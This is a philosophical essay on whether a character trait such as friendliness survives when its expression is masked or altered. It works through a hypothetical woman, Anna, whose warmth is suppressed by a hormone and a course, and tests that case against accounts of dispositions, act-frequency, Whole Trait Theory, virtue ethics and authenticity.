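Kittle's other variable is the strength of the link between the stimulus and the manifestation. A soluble tablet dissolves almost every time someone puts it in water, but a man can be irascible even if he loses his temper on only half the occasions that provoke him. On Choi's analysis, by contrast, a thing with a disposition would show it whenever the stimulus occurred in ordinary conditions. Kittle suggests that we set the required proportion according to what we want the word for. Scoring in football is difficult, so a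 boy might count both as disposed to take the ball all the way, if he manages it in 30 per cent of the relevant situations, and as disposed to drop it, if he does that in 20 per cent. But if a bird has to fly in 90 per cent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also count as disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10 per cent of cases is enough.

He proposes that two opposing dispositions can't coexist if both require a strong link and their circumstances are either the same or one set falls wholly within the other. When the links are weaker, a thing can have both, and one masks the other whenever it causally interferes with it.

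Suppose that Anna has 100 encounters in a month. She is warm in 35 of them, curt in 60 and neither in the remaining 5. Whether she counts as friendly, curt or both depends on how many encounters of each kind the words require:

| Warm encounters required for "friendly" | Curt encounters required for "curt" | What Anna is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | Both friendly and curt |
| 50 | 50 | Curt only |
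| 30 | 70 | Friendly only |
| 50 | 70 | Neither |

If the two thresholds add up to more than 100, nobody can meet both, since no encounter is both warm and curt. With thresholds of 60 and 60, for example, nobody can be both friendly and curt in the same circumstances. A lower total makes the combination possible but doesn't guarantee it. With thresholds of 40 and 50, Anna still misses the one for friendliness.

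Her curtness could also be concentrated in one place. Suppose 40 of the encounters happen at work, where she is curt 38 times and warm once, and the other 60 happen elsewhere, where she is curt 22 times and warm 34 times. She is then curt in 95 per cent of her encounters at work, which would satisfy almost any threshold for a disposition to be curt there. If 30 warm encounters in 100 are enough for friendliness in general, her 35 make her a friendly person with a strong disposition to be curt at work.

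But 30 in 100 may not be enough. The low figure for football makes sense because even the best players often fail to score. Replying warmly to a greeting is easier, and most people would probably expect a friendly person to do so more often than not. By that standard, Anna would be curt only, as in the second row of the table.

In *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, Choi (2017) argues that Kittle's attempt fails and that no principled line between the two sorts of case is in sight. According to Turyn, who agrees with him about this case, Choi treats the dropped football as another disposition that shows only with a certain probability. The same description would fit Anna if warmth fails to arise in her 60 curt encounters. But if she begins to smile at her neighbour and the habit from the course cuts the smile short, something has interfered, and it is more natural to speak of a mask.

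A more serious limit of Kittle's account is that it helps only with someone who still shows the disposition fairly often. Clarke's strong man *never* lifts a heavy object once he has the strength-sapping property, so no threshold above zero lets him count as strong in his circumstances. The same is true of Anna's friendliness if she is curt at every encounter. One could specify special circumstances, as with the bird in a vacuum, and say that she is disposed to be warm when the hormone is not in her body. However, Kittle's own examples of circumstances are temperatures, heights and weather, which are all external to the thing. If changes inside the thing also counted as circumstances, the butter would be disposed to cut wood when it has turned to steel.

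### Holding one property fixed

Other accounts of dispositions that rely on proportions have the same difficulty. Manley and Wasserman consider possible cases that vary such things as the height of a glass's drop and the hardness of the floor. This works well for packing material, because most possible drops involve no packing. But the cases vary what is *outside* the object. An inner mask stays with the object, so the berry still has its skin in most cases and Anna still has her altered body chemistry in all or most of hers. Barbara Vetter leaves out the stimulus and considers only the proportion of possible cases in which the object would show the response. That doesn't help, because the inner mask is still present.

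Philosophers who believe in powers can more easily accept inner masks. They hold that at least some of a thing's basic properties are by nature directed towards certain effects, and that having such a property is enough for having the disposition, whatever else is true of the thing. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum compare powers to forces that add up. Suppose that Anna's old warmth pushes her towards a friendly reply with a strength of 6, the hormone pushes the other way with a strength of 4, and she replies warmly only if the total reaches 3. The total is 2, so she nods and walks on, but the push of 6 remains. The total would be the same if the opposing push came from outside her, for example from a manager. The drawback is that this explanation requires accepting powers as a basic part of the world.

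A more recent account, from 2024, gets a similar result without powers. It treats a disposition as a contribution that one of a thing's properties makes to what happens. To find out what a property contributes, hold that property fixed and let everything else vary in every way the laws of nature allow, including the rest of the thing itself. Consider all the possible situations in which an object made of thin porcelain stands where a certain vase stands now. In a large proportion of those in which something strikes it, it breaks. Being made of thin porcelain therefore favours breaking, and the vase is fragile. Being green does not favour breaking, so a green rubber boot isn't fragile on account of its colour. More exactly:

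*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x has some intrinsic property P such that, among the lawful possibilities in which something in x's place has P, it does M in a sufficient proportion of those in which C occurs.*

The berry now counts as poisonous, because many possible berries with the same flesh chemistry lack the indigestible skin and harm whoever eats them. For Anna, one would hold fixed the brain condition that used to make her warm. Suppose that people with that condition reply warmly to a greeting in 70 per cent of the possible situations. Anna is then disposed to be friendly, even though she replies warmly to nobody. If one also holds the effects of the hormone fixed, the proportion might drop to 5 per cent. The hormone has undermined her friendliness without removing it. She can also be disposed both to be warm and to be curt without contradiction, because a different property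 favours each.

The 70 per cent figure is a generous assumption. If everything else can vary, so can the rest of her brain, including the other abilities she needs to greet someone. A condition that makes someone warm only in combination with many other things may not favour warmth much on its own.

The account also makes it easy for a thing to have a disposition. Choi imagines that food scientists find a lethal compound in every grain of rice, together with an antidote that makes it harmless. By the definition above, rice would be poisonous. Choi objects that we use words like "poisonous" to decide what is safe to eat, and that the definition would make them useless for this purpose. A defender can reply by distinguishing two senses of "poisonous". Ashwell calls a disposition "superficial" if nothing internal prevents it from showing in ordinary conditions. Someone who tells dinner guests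 that the rice isn't poisonous means only that it isn't superficially poisonous, which is true.

If "friendly" has these two senses, much of the disagreement about Anna comes from people using the word differently. A colleague deciding whether to sit next to her at lunch wants to know whether she is superficially friendly, and she isn't. Her sister, wondering whether the person she grew up with is still there, is asking about the deeper sense. The privileging problem remains, because by the same definition Anna also has a deep disposition to be curt, and nothing in the definition makes her friendliness more truly hers than her curtness.

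### Masks on a person

A mask can completely block a disposition in something as simple as a glass or a robot, but in people the interference is usually partial. Turyn defines a mask as something present that plays a causal part in making a thing show its disposition less often or less fully than it would without the mask. If a glass would break in 50 per cent of drops without bubble wrap and 20 per cent with it, the wrap is a mask even when the glass happens to break. Wrap that lets the glass chip but not shatter is also a mask. By this definition, a hormone that cut Anna's warm greetings from 90 in 100 to 35 could be a mask, and so could one that turned a hug into a smile.

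The definition can't show that Anna's friendliness has survived, though. It compares what a thing would do with and without the mask *while the thing keeps the property that gives it the disposition*, and whether Anna has kept that property is what is in dispute. Turyn also stays neutral on whether masks can be internal.

Turyn's later work does include masks that are states of a person. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn 2026) describes a man under great stress at work who snaps at a friend, and a woman with depression who breaks her promise to collect someone from the airport. Turyn thinks stress masks the man's ability to judge what he should say, and depression partly masks the woman's ability to keep her promise. He uses this to explain why we blame them less than we otherwise would. The examples are persuasive, but they concern abilities, and a person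 can have an ability without being disposed to use it, as with the capacity to smoke.

The same article discusses a case from the philosopher Derk Pereboom that is closer to Anna's hormone. Neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make a man called Plum reason more selfishly just before he decides whether to kill someone, and he decides to do it. Turyn argues that the intervention masks Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, and also mimics it, since Plum still reaches a decision. In another version, the neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth to reason selfishly much of the time. Turyn thinks nothing is masked in this version, because the decision comes wholly from abilities Plum has. He treats implanting new dispositions as a further kind of case, because it alters the man's dispositions rather than merely interfering with them. A hormone that pushes Anna towards curtness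 for a few hours after each dose resembles the radio device, while one that has permanently changed how she responds to people looks more like an implant.

Warmth that appears once an obstacle is gone may be new. Turyn, in *Masks, Finks, and Gender*, discusses McKitrick's view that a person's gender identity consists of dispositions to behave in certain ways. Some genderqueer people, whose identities fall outside the categories of man and woman, never say so in public because they fear losing their jobs or being attacked. Turyn counts these dangers as masks on dispositions they already have. But some people who are now men or women would *come* to identify as genderqueer if the dangers disappeared. He thinks they don't have the dispositions yet and would acquire them in the new conditions. Similarly, Anna might be so relieved to finish an unpleasant treatment that she becomes warm towards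 everyone, including people she never much liked. Her warmth after the last dose would then be poor evidence of whether she was still friendly when she was curt. The second of Tugby's conditions excludes such a case, since the relief is a positive change in her.

### What could come out of Anna

Tugby's first condition requires Anna to have a part that we would ordinarily think makes her friendly. People know that muscles make a man strong and that a charged battery makes a robot dangerous, but they have no everyday idea of which part of a woman makes her friendly. In version 3, her feelings can serve as that part. She is still glad to see her neighbour, and most people would accept that this gladness used to make her ask about his family. In the other versions, whether she meets the condition depends on a guess about her brain.

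The second condition is easiest to meet if the hormone has no lasting effect. Suppose it blocks a signal in her brain while it is in her blood, and her body clears it within days. Clearing it removes a substance from her without adding anything new. If the old source of her warmth is also intact, she resembles Batfink without its modulator, and we should say that she was friendly throughout. If the hormone has instead changed how her cells respond, that change remains after the hormone has gone. Restoring their old response would mean altering the cells again, which is a positive change. She would then be closer to aluminium, which someone can make liable to corrode only by turning it into something else.

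This division doesn't quite match the one between versions 1 and 2. An implant under Anna's skin might release the hormone for the rest of her life, making her permanently curt. If the hormone has had no lasting effects, a surgeon could restore her warmth by taking the implant out, without adding anything to her. She is therefore still friendly by Tugby's removal test, although her friends may never see any sign of it, but not by Fara's rule, which allows only temporary masks. A short treatment might instead alter her cells in a way that they later repair by themselves. Her warmth would return, but only through positive changes, so she would fail the removal test during the months when she was curt. The test therefore differs from the proposal that a trait was there all along if it comes back without being relearned.

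What she learned on the course is harder to assess. She may have resolved to stop trying to please people, and so keeps her answers short. The 2024 account of contributions describes a similar case, a man called John who has always rambled when nervous and has resolved to stop. He now rambles less than most people, but it takes constant effort, and he would start again if his resolve weakened. He is plausibly still disposed to ramble, since otherwise he would have nothing to hold back. If Anna has to stop herself from chatting each time her neighbour says good morning, she is plausibly still disposed to be friendly. She could drop the resolution tomorrow without needing to acquire anything in its place.

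After months of practice, though, Anna may give short answers without effort, and when the neighbour asks for a favour, she may see an imposition where she used to see a chance to help. It is then unclear what could be removed to bring her friendliness back. If the course worked by changing how strongly existing connections in her brain respond, it altered some of the connections her friendliness depended on, rather than adding a block that could be taken away. To undo this, she would have to practise noticing when people need something and being pleased to be asked, which is how someone who had never been friendly would have to begin.

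## The view that a character trait lasts only while it is shown

The arguments about inner masks extend conclusions about glasses, berries and robots to people, which is risky if people's traits work differently. A vase can be fragile for a thousand years without breaking, but it is much harder to believe that a woman could be friendly all her life without ever saying, thinking or feeling anything friendly. If people have to show a trait to have it, Anna may have lost hers regardless of what is still in her brain.

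### Traits that a person has never shown

In *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, Alvarez (2017) compares character traits with physical dispositions such as elasticity and conductivity. She argues that the two differ in their manifestations, stimulus conditions and causal bases, so philosophers should re-examine the assumption that traits are dispositions.

She holds that a person has a trait only if they have manifested it in some way, a principle she calls Dependence. A glass can be fragile without ever having broken, but someone who has never shown bravery is not brave. At most, they *would* be brave if the occasion arose.

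The American philosophers Christian Miller and Richard Brandt disagree with this view. They think someone could be timid without ever having shown it, because nothing had ever called for it. *What Makes Character Change Possible?* (Luo 2024) quotes Alvarez's reply that the stimulus for most traits is easy to come by. A glass needs something to strike it before it shows its fragility, but a prisoner in solitary confinement can still have malicious thoughts or generous intentions towards people she only imagines. She needs little more than consciousness and basic mental abilities. So a lack of opportunity can't explain why someone has gone through life without one friendly thought.

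Dependence also implies that a trait's causal basis is not enough for having the trait. A glass's structure is enough to make it fragile, even if the glass is a minute old, but no condition of a person's brain would be enough to make her friendly. Suppose Anna has a twin who has taken the hormone since infancy and has never had a warm thought, and the two women's brains are now alike in every relevant way. The twin is not friendly, but Anna may still be, because she has a friendly past. Choi's duplicate test would then be useless for traits, since an exact copy of Anna made this morning would have no past.

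It seems odd that two women with the same brain and the same present conduct could differ in character. But Alvarez accepts a verdict of this kind in a case that the philosopher Stephen Mumford discusses. Someone has faced danger only when drunk or affected by food additives, so she has never acted bravely. Mumford doubts that there is any fact about her bravery. Alvarez answers that she is not brave, although perhaps she would have been if nothing had incapacitated her.

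Like Anna, this person has a chemical in her body that stops her from acting well. But she has never shown the trait, and Anna showed hers for years.

### Acquiring a trait and keeping it

Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- The acquiring claim: a person does not have a trait until she has shown it.
- The keeping claim: a person does not still have a trait unless she goes on showing it.

Dependence is the claim that a person must manifest a trait to acquire it, and Anna meets that condition. Alvarez says explicitly that she does not mean that people have a trait only while they manifest it. Only this second claim implies that Anna's friendliness is gone.

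One of Alvarez's remarks gives some support to the keeping claim. She thinks that a single act can sometimes be enough for us to call a person courageous, but that if the person never again shows any sign of courage, it becomes doubtful that she is courageous, as opposed to having acted courageously once. This doubt is about whether the person ever had the trait. Nobody doubts that Anna had the trait during her friendly years, so the remark gives little reason to think that she has since lost it.

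The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire comes closer to the keeping claim in *Dispositions*, an article of 1953. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, explain his view. To call a man generous is to say that "generous" is so far the right word to sum up the general trend of his conduct and calculations. He can have lapses. If two people disagree about him, they can settle the matter only by weighing one set of actual incidents against another. (Alvarez notes that Hampshire also accepted Dependence but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He thought it showed that traits *are* dispositions, unlike causal properties such as being magnetised.)

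On Hampshire's account, a trait word describes the past and does not predict anything. But it normally implies that the person's character is "so far continuing the same", which looks false of Anna, so it is natural to say that she *was* friendly until the spring.

It is less clear how much of the past the word "warm" should sum up. Suppose Anna has 100 encounters a month. She was warm in 90 of them for five years, but in only 10 for the last six months. Over the whole record, she has been warm 83 per cent of the time. If the whole record counts, warm encounters will remain in the majority until she has been this curt for five years.

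### Counting acts

The psychologists Buss and Craik turned Hampshire's idea into a method of measurement. They treat a disposition as a summary of how often someone performs a certain kind of act while observed over a set period, compared with a norm for such acts. In their example, the period is one week.

Buss and Craik also studied which acts best exemplify a trait. For *The frequency concept of disposition* (1980), students and experts rated how typical 100 acts were of a dominant person, and 83 other students reported which of the acts they had ever performed. Having performed any one act was only weakly related to a student's scores on two standard dominance questionnaires, with average correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. The number of acts performed out of the 25 most typical correlated with the scores at 0.48 and 0.67 among the men, and at 0.31 and 0.47 among the women. Both the acts and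 the questionnaire answers were self-reported. Still, the study supports the ordinary assumption that one curt reply is poor evidence about Anna and a long run of them is much better.

One of the most typical aloof acts on Buss and Craik's list is giving a one-word answer to someone who is trying to start a conversation. Anna's nod is close to that. In all three versions, the method would class her as aloof if an observer followed her for a week now, because it counts what she does, regardless of what caused it or how long it will last.

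That verdict conflicts less with Tugby's than it seems to. Buss and Craik deny that a disposition explains the acts it summarises. They treat finding a regularity in someone's conduct as a separate task from finding its cause. They could accept that the condition which once made Anna warm is still in her brain, but they would not call that condition her friendliness.

### How long a lapse has to be

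Suppose a friendly woman falls into a coma for ten years. Alvarez's reply about the prisoner does not apply to her, because she isn't conscious and has no thoughts. If people lose a trait after a certain time without showing it, she has surely lost hers. But if she wakes up, sees a nurse and asks whether he has had a long shift, it would be natural to say that she is as friendly as ever, and strange to say that she has become friendly again.

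A lapse is better measured by the number of occasions someone has let pass. Alston states this idea most exactly in his 1975 article *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*. For Alston, to call someone very cooperative is to say that she would comply with a large proportion of a representative set of reasonable requests. He suggests counting situations as the person perceives them, so a request she never noticed does not count against her. Similarly, a woman in a coma does not count as failing to return greetings, because she perceives none.

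The prisoner in solitary confinement is different, because she still has occasions to be friendly, at least in thought. She may think fondly of her sister, or hear a guard coughing and hope he gets better. If she spends ten years thinking contemptuously of everyone she knows, it is reasonable to say that her friendliness has gone, even though she has been unkind to nobody.

Anna's lapse is already long by this measure, though it has lasted only six months. At 100 encounters a month, she has had 600 chances to be warm and has missed 540 of them.

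Some of those chances may not count, because people often blame a background condition when someone fails to act in character. Luo lists severe emotional disturbance, serious depression, extreme fatigue, intoxication and tranquillisers. If a woman snaps at everyone during two weeks of high fever, those occasions don't count against her friendliness. If the hormone belongs on the list, we learn no more about Anna's character from the months of treatment than we would from a coma. If it doesn't, she has repeatedly failed to show the trait. So before applying the keeping claim, we must decide whether the hormone interferes with Anna's character or has changed it, which is what Choi and Tugby disagree about. The course is harder to treat as an excuse, because nobody would normally list evening classes with fever and tranquillisers.

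Perhaps continuing to show a trait is only *evidence* of still having it, which is how Doris treats conduct in *Character and Consistency*. The keeping claim is much more plausible on this reading. Anna's 540 cool encounters are a good reason to think she has lost her friendliness, but a better explanation of them could outweigh that reason. The coma also favours this reading, since a lack of friendly acts is not evidence either way when there was no chance of any.

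### Traits as distributions of momentary states

Whole Trait Theory, from the American psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme, combines a description of what someone is like with an explanation of what makes them that way. The philosophical paper *Against Reductivist Character Realism* explains that, in this theory, people pass through short-lived personality states, such as an hour of being talkative and energetic. Plotting all of someone's states over a couple of weeks gives a "density distribution". People are consistent in their distribution as a whole rather than in single states. Generous people have ungenerous moments, but the centre of their distribution is higher than other people's.

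That distribution is the descriptive part of a trait. The explanatory part is the set of processes that cause the states, including how the person interprets situations and what she is trying to achieve. A study by McCabe and Fleeson, cited by Fleeson and Jayawickreme, found that people's goals at the moment predicted 50 to 75 per cent of the variance in their states.

Suppose Anna rates how friendly she is being, on a scale from 1 to 7, five times a day for two weeks. Before the course and the treatment, her 70 ratings might have centred on 5.5, with a few 2s on bad days. Now they centre on 2.5, with a few 5s. Her level of friendliness has dropped, and in version 1 it will rise again when the treatment stops. The theory treats this as a change of degree, which fits Anna, who was not always warm before and is not always cold now.

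It also makes it hard to claim that Anna's old friendliness persists despite her new ratings. Fleeson and Jayawickreme say that the explanatory part of a trait implies a descriptive part as its direct output, and vice versa. If the course has given Anna the goal of protecting her time, a process that produces her states has changed, and so has the trait. But a change in her office could lower the ratings just as much, so someone who uses the theory has to look at the processes, not just the distribution, to tell whether Anna or her surroundings have changed.

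### Traits as clusters of mental dispositions

Miller holds that a trait is a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires, and that whoever has the cluster necessarily has the trait. Anna's friendliness might include dispositions to want her neighbour to be well and to believe that his troubles are worth her time. The cluster does not include actual conduct, so Miller can reject both the acquiring claim and the keeping claim.

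Miller's treatment of helpfulness suggests how he might classify the hormone. Moods, embarrassment and anger affect how much people help, but he counts them as outside influences that enable or inhibit the helping trait, not as parts of it. If the hormone only puts Anna in a bad mood, it inhibits a friendliness that she still has. This holds in version 2 as well as version 1, because a permanent bad mood is still a mood. But if the course has taught her to see requests for help as impositions, it has changed one of the dispositions in the cluster, so she has lost part of the trait.

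Miller also doubts that most people have the virtues others credit them with. Miller (2023) argues that fifty years of psychological research show moral character to be much more complex than the four traditional Aristotelian categories, and he proposes the idea of mixed character instead. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *moral character an empirical theory*, people with mixed traits only sometimes do what a virtuous person would do, and when they do, they often act partly from self-interest, lingering guilt or a good mood.

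Anna may always have been warm when she was cheerful and curt when she felt under pressure, and have lived for years in conditions that kept her cheerful. The hormone would then have changed how often she feels under pressure, but not her mixed trait. Her friends would be right that her underlying trait has not changed, but wrong about what it was.

Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* objects that Miller's theory makes most of our everyday judgments of character false. Westra argues that the evidence does not support one of the theory's key predictions, and that people's judgments of each other converge on real psychological properties. If so, the long-standing agreement among Anna's friends is some evidence that she was friendly.

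### The objection to building traits out of smaller parts

*Against Reductivist Character Realism* argues that both theories get the order of explanation wrong. They explain a trait by smaller mental dispositions or processes, so they must also explain why those particular parts make up friendliness and not, say, politeness. That explanation is circular if it mentions friendliness. If it does not, some people will have the trait without the listed parts, or the parts without the trait.

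One example is a desert hermit, famous for fasting, who has eaten with six different visitors in one day and urges a seventh to join him in another meal. A list of the parts of temperance would presumably include a disposition to stop eating after a moderate amount. The hermit has repeatedly eaten past that point, but he is doing so out of hospitality and nobody would call him a glutton. Mrs Jellyby, in Dickens's *Bleak House*, is the opposite case. She devotes herself to distant good causes while her own children go hungry. According to the paper, she meets Miller's conditions for generosity but isn't generous.

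Miller offered those conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so Mrs Jellyby doesn't refute him. Mother Teresa, another example in the paper, doesn't refute him either. Miller says that generous acts go beyond what morality requires, and she thought her work with the poor was her duty. But she could have been wrong about that, and his condition, as the paper quotes it, is about what morality requires, not what the giver believes. The paper concedes that a better list might escape particular counterexamples, and says only that the prospects are bleak.

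The example of the hermit shows that conduct can reverse while a trait stays the same. If Anna's neighbour had just lost his wife and wanted to be left alone, a nod might be the friendliest thing she could offer. On the view favoured in the paper, the trait comes first and explains why she forms different desires in different situations. This doesn't show that Anna is still friendly in the story as told, because she is curt with everyone and no kind purpose explains it.

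### Warm feelings without warm conduct

In version 3, Anna is still glad to see her neighbour when she closes the door on him, but a count of her acts misses this. In *A theory of traits*, Vollmer (1993) criticises such counts for treating all traits as dispositions to behave. He thinks that some traits are purely behavioural, some purely mental and some both. Punctuality is plausibly purely behavioural, since how a man feels about being on time doesn't affect whether he is punctual. Friendliness seems to be both behavioural and mental.

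Alston tests how much a trait word implies about conduct by asking whether we can apply it, without contradiction, to someone who rarely acts that way. We can't call a man very cooperative if he rarely complies with reasonable requests. But we can say that he has a strong need for close relationships and rarely does anything about it, perhaps because he fears rejection. Similarly, someone who rarely takes opportunities for social contact can't be very sociable, but she can have a strong need for company.

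Alston explains the difference by how desires work. A desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, produces only a tendency to act, which other tendencies may override. A man who wants to go to a party and to finish a paper has a tendency to walk to the garage and another to walk to the study, but he can't do both. In version 3, Anna's gladness may still give her a tendency to ask about the neighbour's family, but her habit of keeping things short overrides it every time. By Alston's test she is still fond of people and wants their company. Whether she is friendly depends on whether that word works like "cooperative" or like "need".

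Friendliness seems to work like neither. "She is very friendly but hardly ever does anything friendly" sounds wrong, but people do say that a tongue-tied man is nice underneath, and others understand them. Alston himself allows that the responses that make up a trait can be private, such as an introspective person's attention to her own thoughts. If gladness is one of the responses that make up friendliness, version 3 Anna still shows her friendliness several times a day, although nobody else can see it, so even the keeping claim does not imply that she has lost the trait.

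Whole Trait Theory covers feelings as well as behaviour, but a single score for each state works badly in this case. If her feelings still average 5.5 and her behaviour averages 2, the mean of 3.75 describes neither. Separate scores would be more accurate, but they would not give one overall level of friendliness.

Miller holds that, to the degree that a person has a trait, she will exhibit the characteristic behaviour when the same situation recurs. Anna meets the neighbour every morning and does not act in a friendly way. Miller's account might still seem the most favourable to calling her friendly, since the beliefs and desires that made her so may all be in place. But to call her fully friendly, he would have to treat whatever stops her as an inhibitor from outside the trait. This is more plausible for the hormone than for a habit she set out to learn.

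Anna's gladness also counts for less than the prisoner's would, because a woman alone in a cell can show friendliness only by thinking fondly of people. Anna has the same thoughts while the neighbour is standing in front of her asking for a favour, so she could do more.

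## The view that a person's reasons and values decide what her character is

Some philosophers hold that conduct expresses a person's character only when it comes from her own reasons or values. Anna may close the door because she has decided to keep her evenings to herself, or because her neighbour's voice now grates on her and she has no idea why. An onlooker would see the same thing in both cases, but on this view her decision would be evidence of her character, while her irritation would be no more evidence of it than a headache.

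The view comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle that treats good character as central to morality. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, Kamtekar (2004) defends the tradition against situationists, who argue from psychological experiments that circumstances explain far more of people's conduct than traits do. She replies that the experiments test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, independent of how people reason. In virtue ethics, a person's actions come from her character as a whole, which is a more or less integrated set of motivations: her desires, her beliefs about the world, and her ultimate goals and values.

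If Kamtekar is right, we can't tell from Anna's greetings alone whether she is still friendly. Suppose she still believes that her neighbour's troubles matter, and lies awake dismayed at how she spoke to him. Then most of what made her friendly is still in place, and her conduct is out of line with it. If she has instead concluded that people were using her, and now chooses her friends and her evenings accordingly, her reasons and values have changed along with her conduct. Many real cases would fall between these two, and "more or less integrated" gives little help in judging them.

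In *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, Fileva starts with an example that supports the view. A woman with an incapacitating fear of heights refuses to get on a plane, and nobody calls her a coward. Her fear has little to do with what she thinks there is reason to do. Unkindness seems different, because we can argue with an unkind man about whether other people's feelings matter. It would be odd if he answered that reasons were irrelevant and that he disliked kindness as others dislike the smell of petrol.

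### Friendliness as temperament

Fileva reserves "character trait" for traits with a moral side, and classes shyness as a personality trait. Friendliness seems to be partly a character trait and partly a personality trait. Some people talk easily, enjoy company and smile at strangers, and a successful swindler may do all of this. Others are friendly because they care how people are doing. Anna used to remember what people had told her the week before, which takes more than being outgoing.

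If the hormone has only made Anna quieter and less sociable, it has changed her temperament. A reserved woman could still sit with a neighbour when he is ill, but in the story Anna turns him away when he asks for help.

Fileva also thinks that a kind person has to behave kindly at least sometimes, so a woman who feels moved to help but never shows care for others, because she wants to seem tough, is not kind. This counts against calling Anna friendly in version 3, where she feels the old warmth but doesn't act on it. Fileva allows for exceptions, such as a man who is secretly jealous of his wife, but it is hard to make sense of a woman who is secretly friendly to people she shuts the door on.

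### What the course and the hormone change

In its simplest form, the view treats the two parts of Anna's treatment, the course and the hormone, differently. The course can give her reasons to change, such as that her time matters as much as her neighbour's and that a resentful favour is not very kind. If she thinks these over, agrees and becomes curt as a result, the curtness belongs to her character. The hormone gives her no reasons, so if it only makes company hard to bear, she is like the woman who can't get on the plane, and she may still be a friendly person. This would be true even if the change were permanent, because a phobia can last a lifetime and still be a phobia.

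However, a course doesn't always change people by giving them reasons. Suppose Anna's consists of drills. Fifty times an evening, someone asks her for a favour, she says no and the class applauds. Eventually she refuses before she has time to think. She hasn't accepted any reason to refuse, so on the simple view this habit is no more part of her character than a flinch is. But on Handfield and Bird's approach, the habit is a change in Anna herself.

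A hormone might also change what she values. She might hear that her neighbour's wife is ill and no longer see this as a reason to do anything. She explains that other people's problems are not her business, and she lives by that. Her curtness now expresses her values, so the view implies that she has lost her friendliness, although no one argued her out of it. Fileva accepts that chemistry could alter a real trait, and mentions the use of the hormone oxytocin to try to increase trust. She also points out that people can reason their way out of things that are not traits. A therapist may show a frightened flyer the evidence that planes are safer than cars, but that doesn't make the fear a character trait.

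So on this view, what matters is what has changed in Anna, not whether a teacher or a tablet changed it. In practice, one kind of change may lead to another. A woman who finds company tiring for a year may come to think that company isn't worth much.

### Traits that do not rest on reasons

Fileva concludes that a trait doesn't have to rest on reasons. One of her examples is Prétextat Tach, a writer in a novel by Amélie Nothomb, whose contempt for women comes from disgust at their bodies. He is sexist, not just a man with unusual tastes. Some virtues don't rest on reasons either. Huckleberry Finn can't bring himself to give up Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though Huck concludes on reflection that he ought to. Fileva sees virtue in this inability, although it comes from an attachment that Huck doesn't endorse.

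Anna's old warmth may have been similar. Perhaps she never had any view about why neighbours deserve attention and simply liked them because of her upbringing and her glands. If traits had to rest on reasons, she would never have been a friendly person, and the warmth that the hormone took away would never have been part of her character. That is hard to believe, which counts heavily against the simple form of the view.

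Fileva proposes instead that a trait differs from a phobia because moral reasons apply to it. If rats evolved until they could suffer humiliation as people do, revulsion at rats would be a moral failing, much like racism, even if the gut reaction had not changed.

This changes the conclusion about the hormone case. Anna's neighbour can feel humiliated, and there is a moral reason not to shut a door in his face, so her unexplained aversion to him could be a character trait, coldness, even if the hormone caused it. Fileva adds that moral reasons apply to people only because they can reflect on their reactions and control them. If Anna can notice and resist her irritation but goes along with it, it counts as part of her character. If it overwhelms her, it is not part of her character, just as the other woman's fear of heights is not part of hers.

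Anna can be cold without approving of it. Fileva thinks a man can be envious while fighting his envy, although he may not fully have the vice if he controls his behaviour. Similarly, if Anna held back every curt reply, she would be at most partly unfriendly.

Fileva's account also bears on whether Anna's old friendliness can survive alongside her new coldness. Fileva observes that the bravest person may be terrified of spiders, but that nobody can truly value humanity and be a racist. If Anna's aversion is like a phobia, she can have it and still be friendly, but if it is a character trait, it competes with her friendliness, and the more settled it becomes, the harder it is to call her friendly.

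### Approving of one's own desires

Values might also help with the privileging problem, the difficulty of saying why Anna's friendliness is more truly hers than her curtness. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* (Ahlin Marceta, 2020) describes an influential answer from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. On their view, a drug addict's desire for heroin is not authentic, meaning not truly her own, because it conflicts with her higher-level wish to live a long and healthy life. Philosophers say that a person identifies with the desires she approves of at this higher level. If Anna winces at her curtness and wishes she could be warm again, she identifies with her friendliness.

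Critics object that the higher-level wish would need approval from a still higher one, and so on without end. A more practical difficulty for Anna is that the treatment may change what she approves of. Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, imagines a woman, Kelly, who has a brain procedure to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful. It also changes her personality in unforeseen ways, and she is delighted. Her husband Larry suspects that she approves only because the procedure made her approve. The bioethicist Witt raises the same objection about a real patient. Stimulation treatment changed the man's personality and made him welcome the change. Witt concludes that the approval was not the patient's own.

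Varelius replies with a story about Larry, who gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and slept eight hours a night. Some months later he too had a different personality, which he hadn't expected but fully accepted. The new habits worked by changing his brain, not by giving him arguments, yet most people would regard his approval as his own. Varelius concludes that Kelly's approval can be her own as well. *The Medicalization of Love* makes a similar argument in response to the worry that a bonding drug would make someone more trusting than she "really is". It points out that massage and couples therapy release some of the same substances, and it is hard to see how they make anyone inauthentic.

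These comparisons show that chemistry alone doesn't make a change foreign to a person, but they don't show that Anna is still friendly. If she now approves of being curt, and the approval is her own, she identifies with her curtness just as she identified with her warmth a year ago. Asking what she approves of therefore gives a different answer about her character at each date, and no way to rank the two.

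One could instead look at where a desire came from. Ahlin Marceta suggests that we may judge a desire inauthentic to the extent that it departs from how the person's identity has developed and has causes alien to her. His theory fits the case of a 40-year-old man who suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. The interest disappeared when doctors removed a brain tumour and came back when the tumour did. Anna's curtness departs from her history, and a prescribed hormone is plausibly an alien cause, while a course she chose and understood is not. But Ahlin Marceta offers the theory only for patients whose condition may lead them to make harmful decisions, and both the departure from a person's history and the alienness of the causes come in degrees.

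### Feeling oneself only on Prozac

He admits that his theory can't account for people who feel that a drug has made them authentic. In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described such a patient, whom he called Tess. She had been abused as a child and was depressed. On the antidepressant Prozac, her work and her relationships improved remarkably. She stopped taking it after nine months, and about eight months later she told Kramer that she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself."

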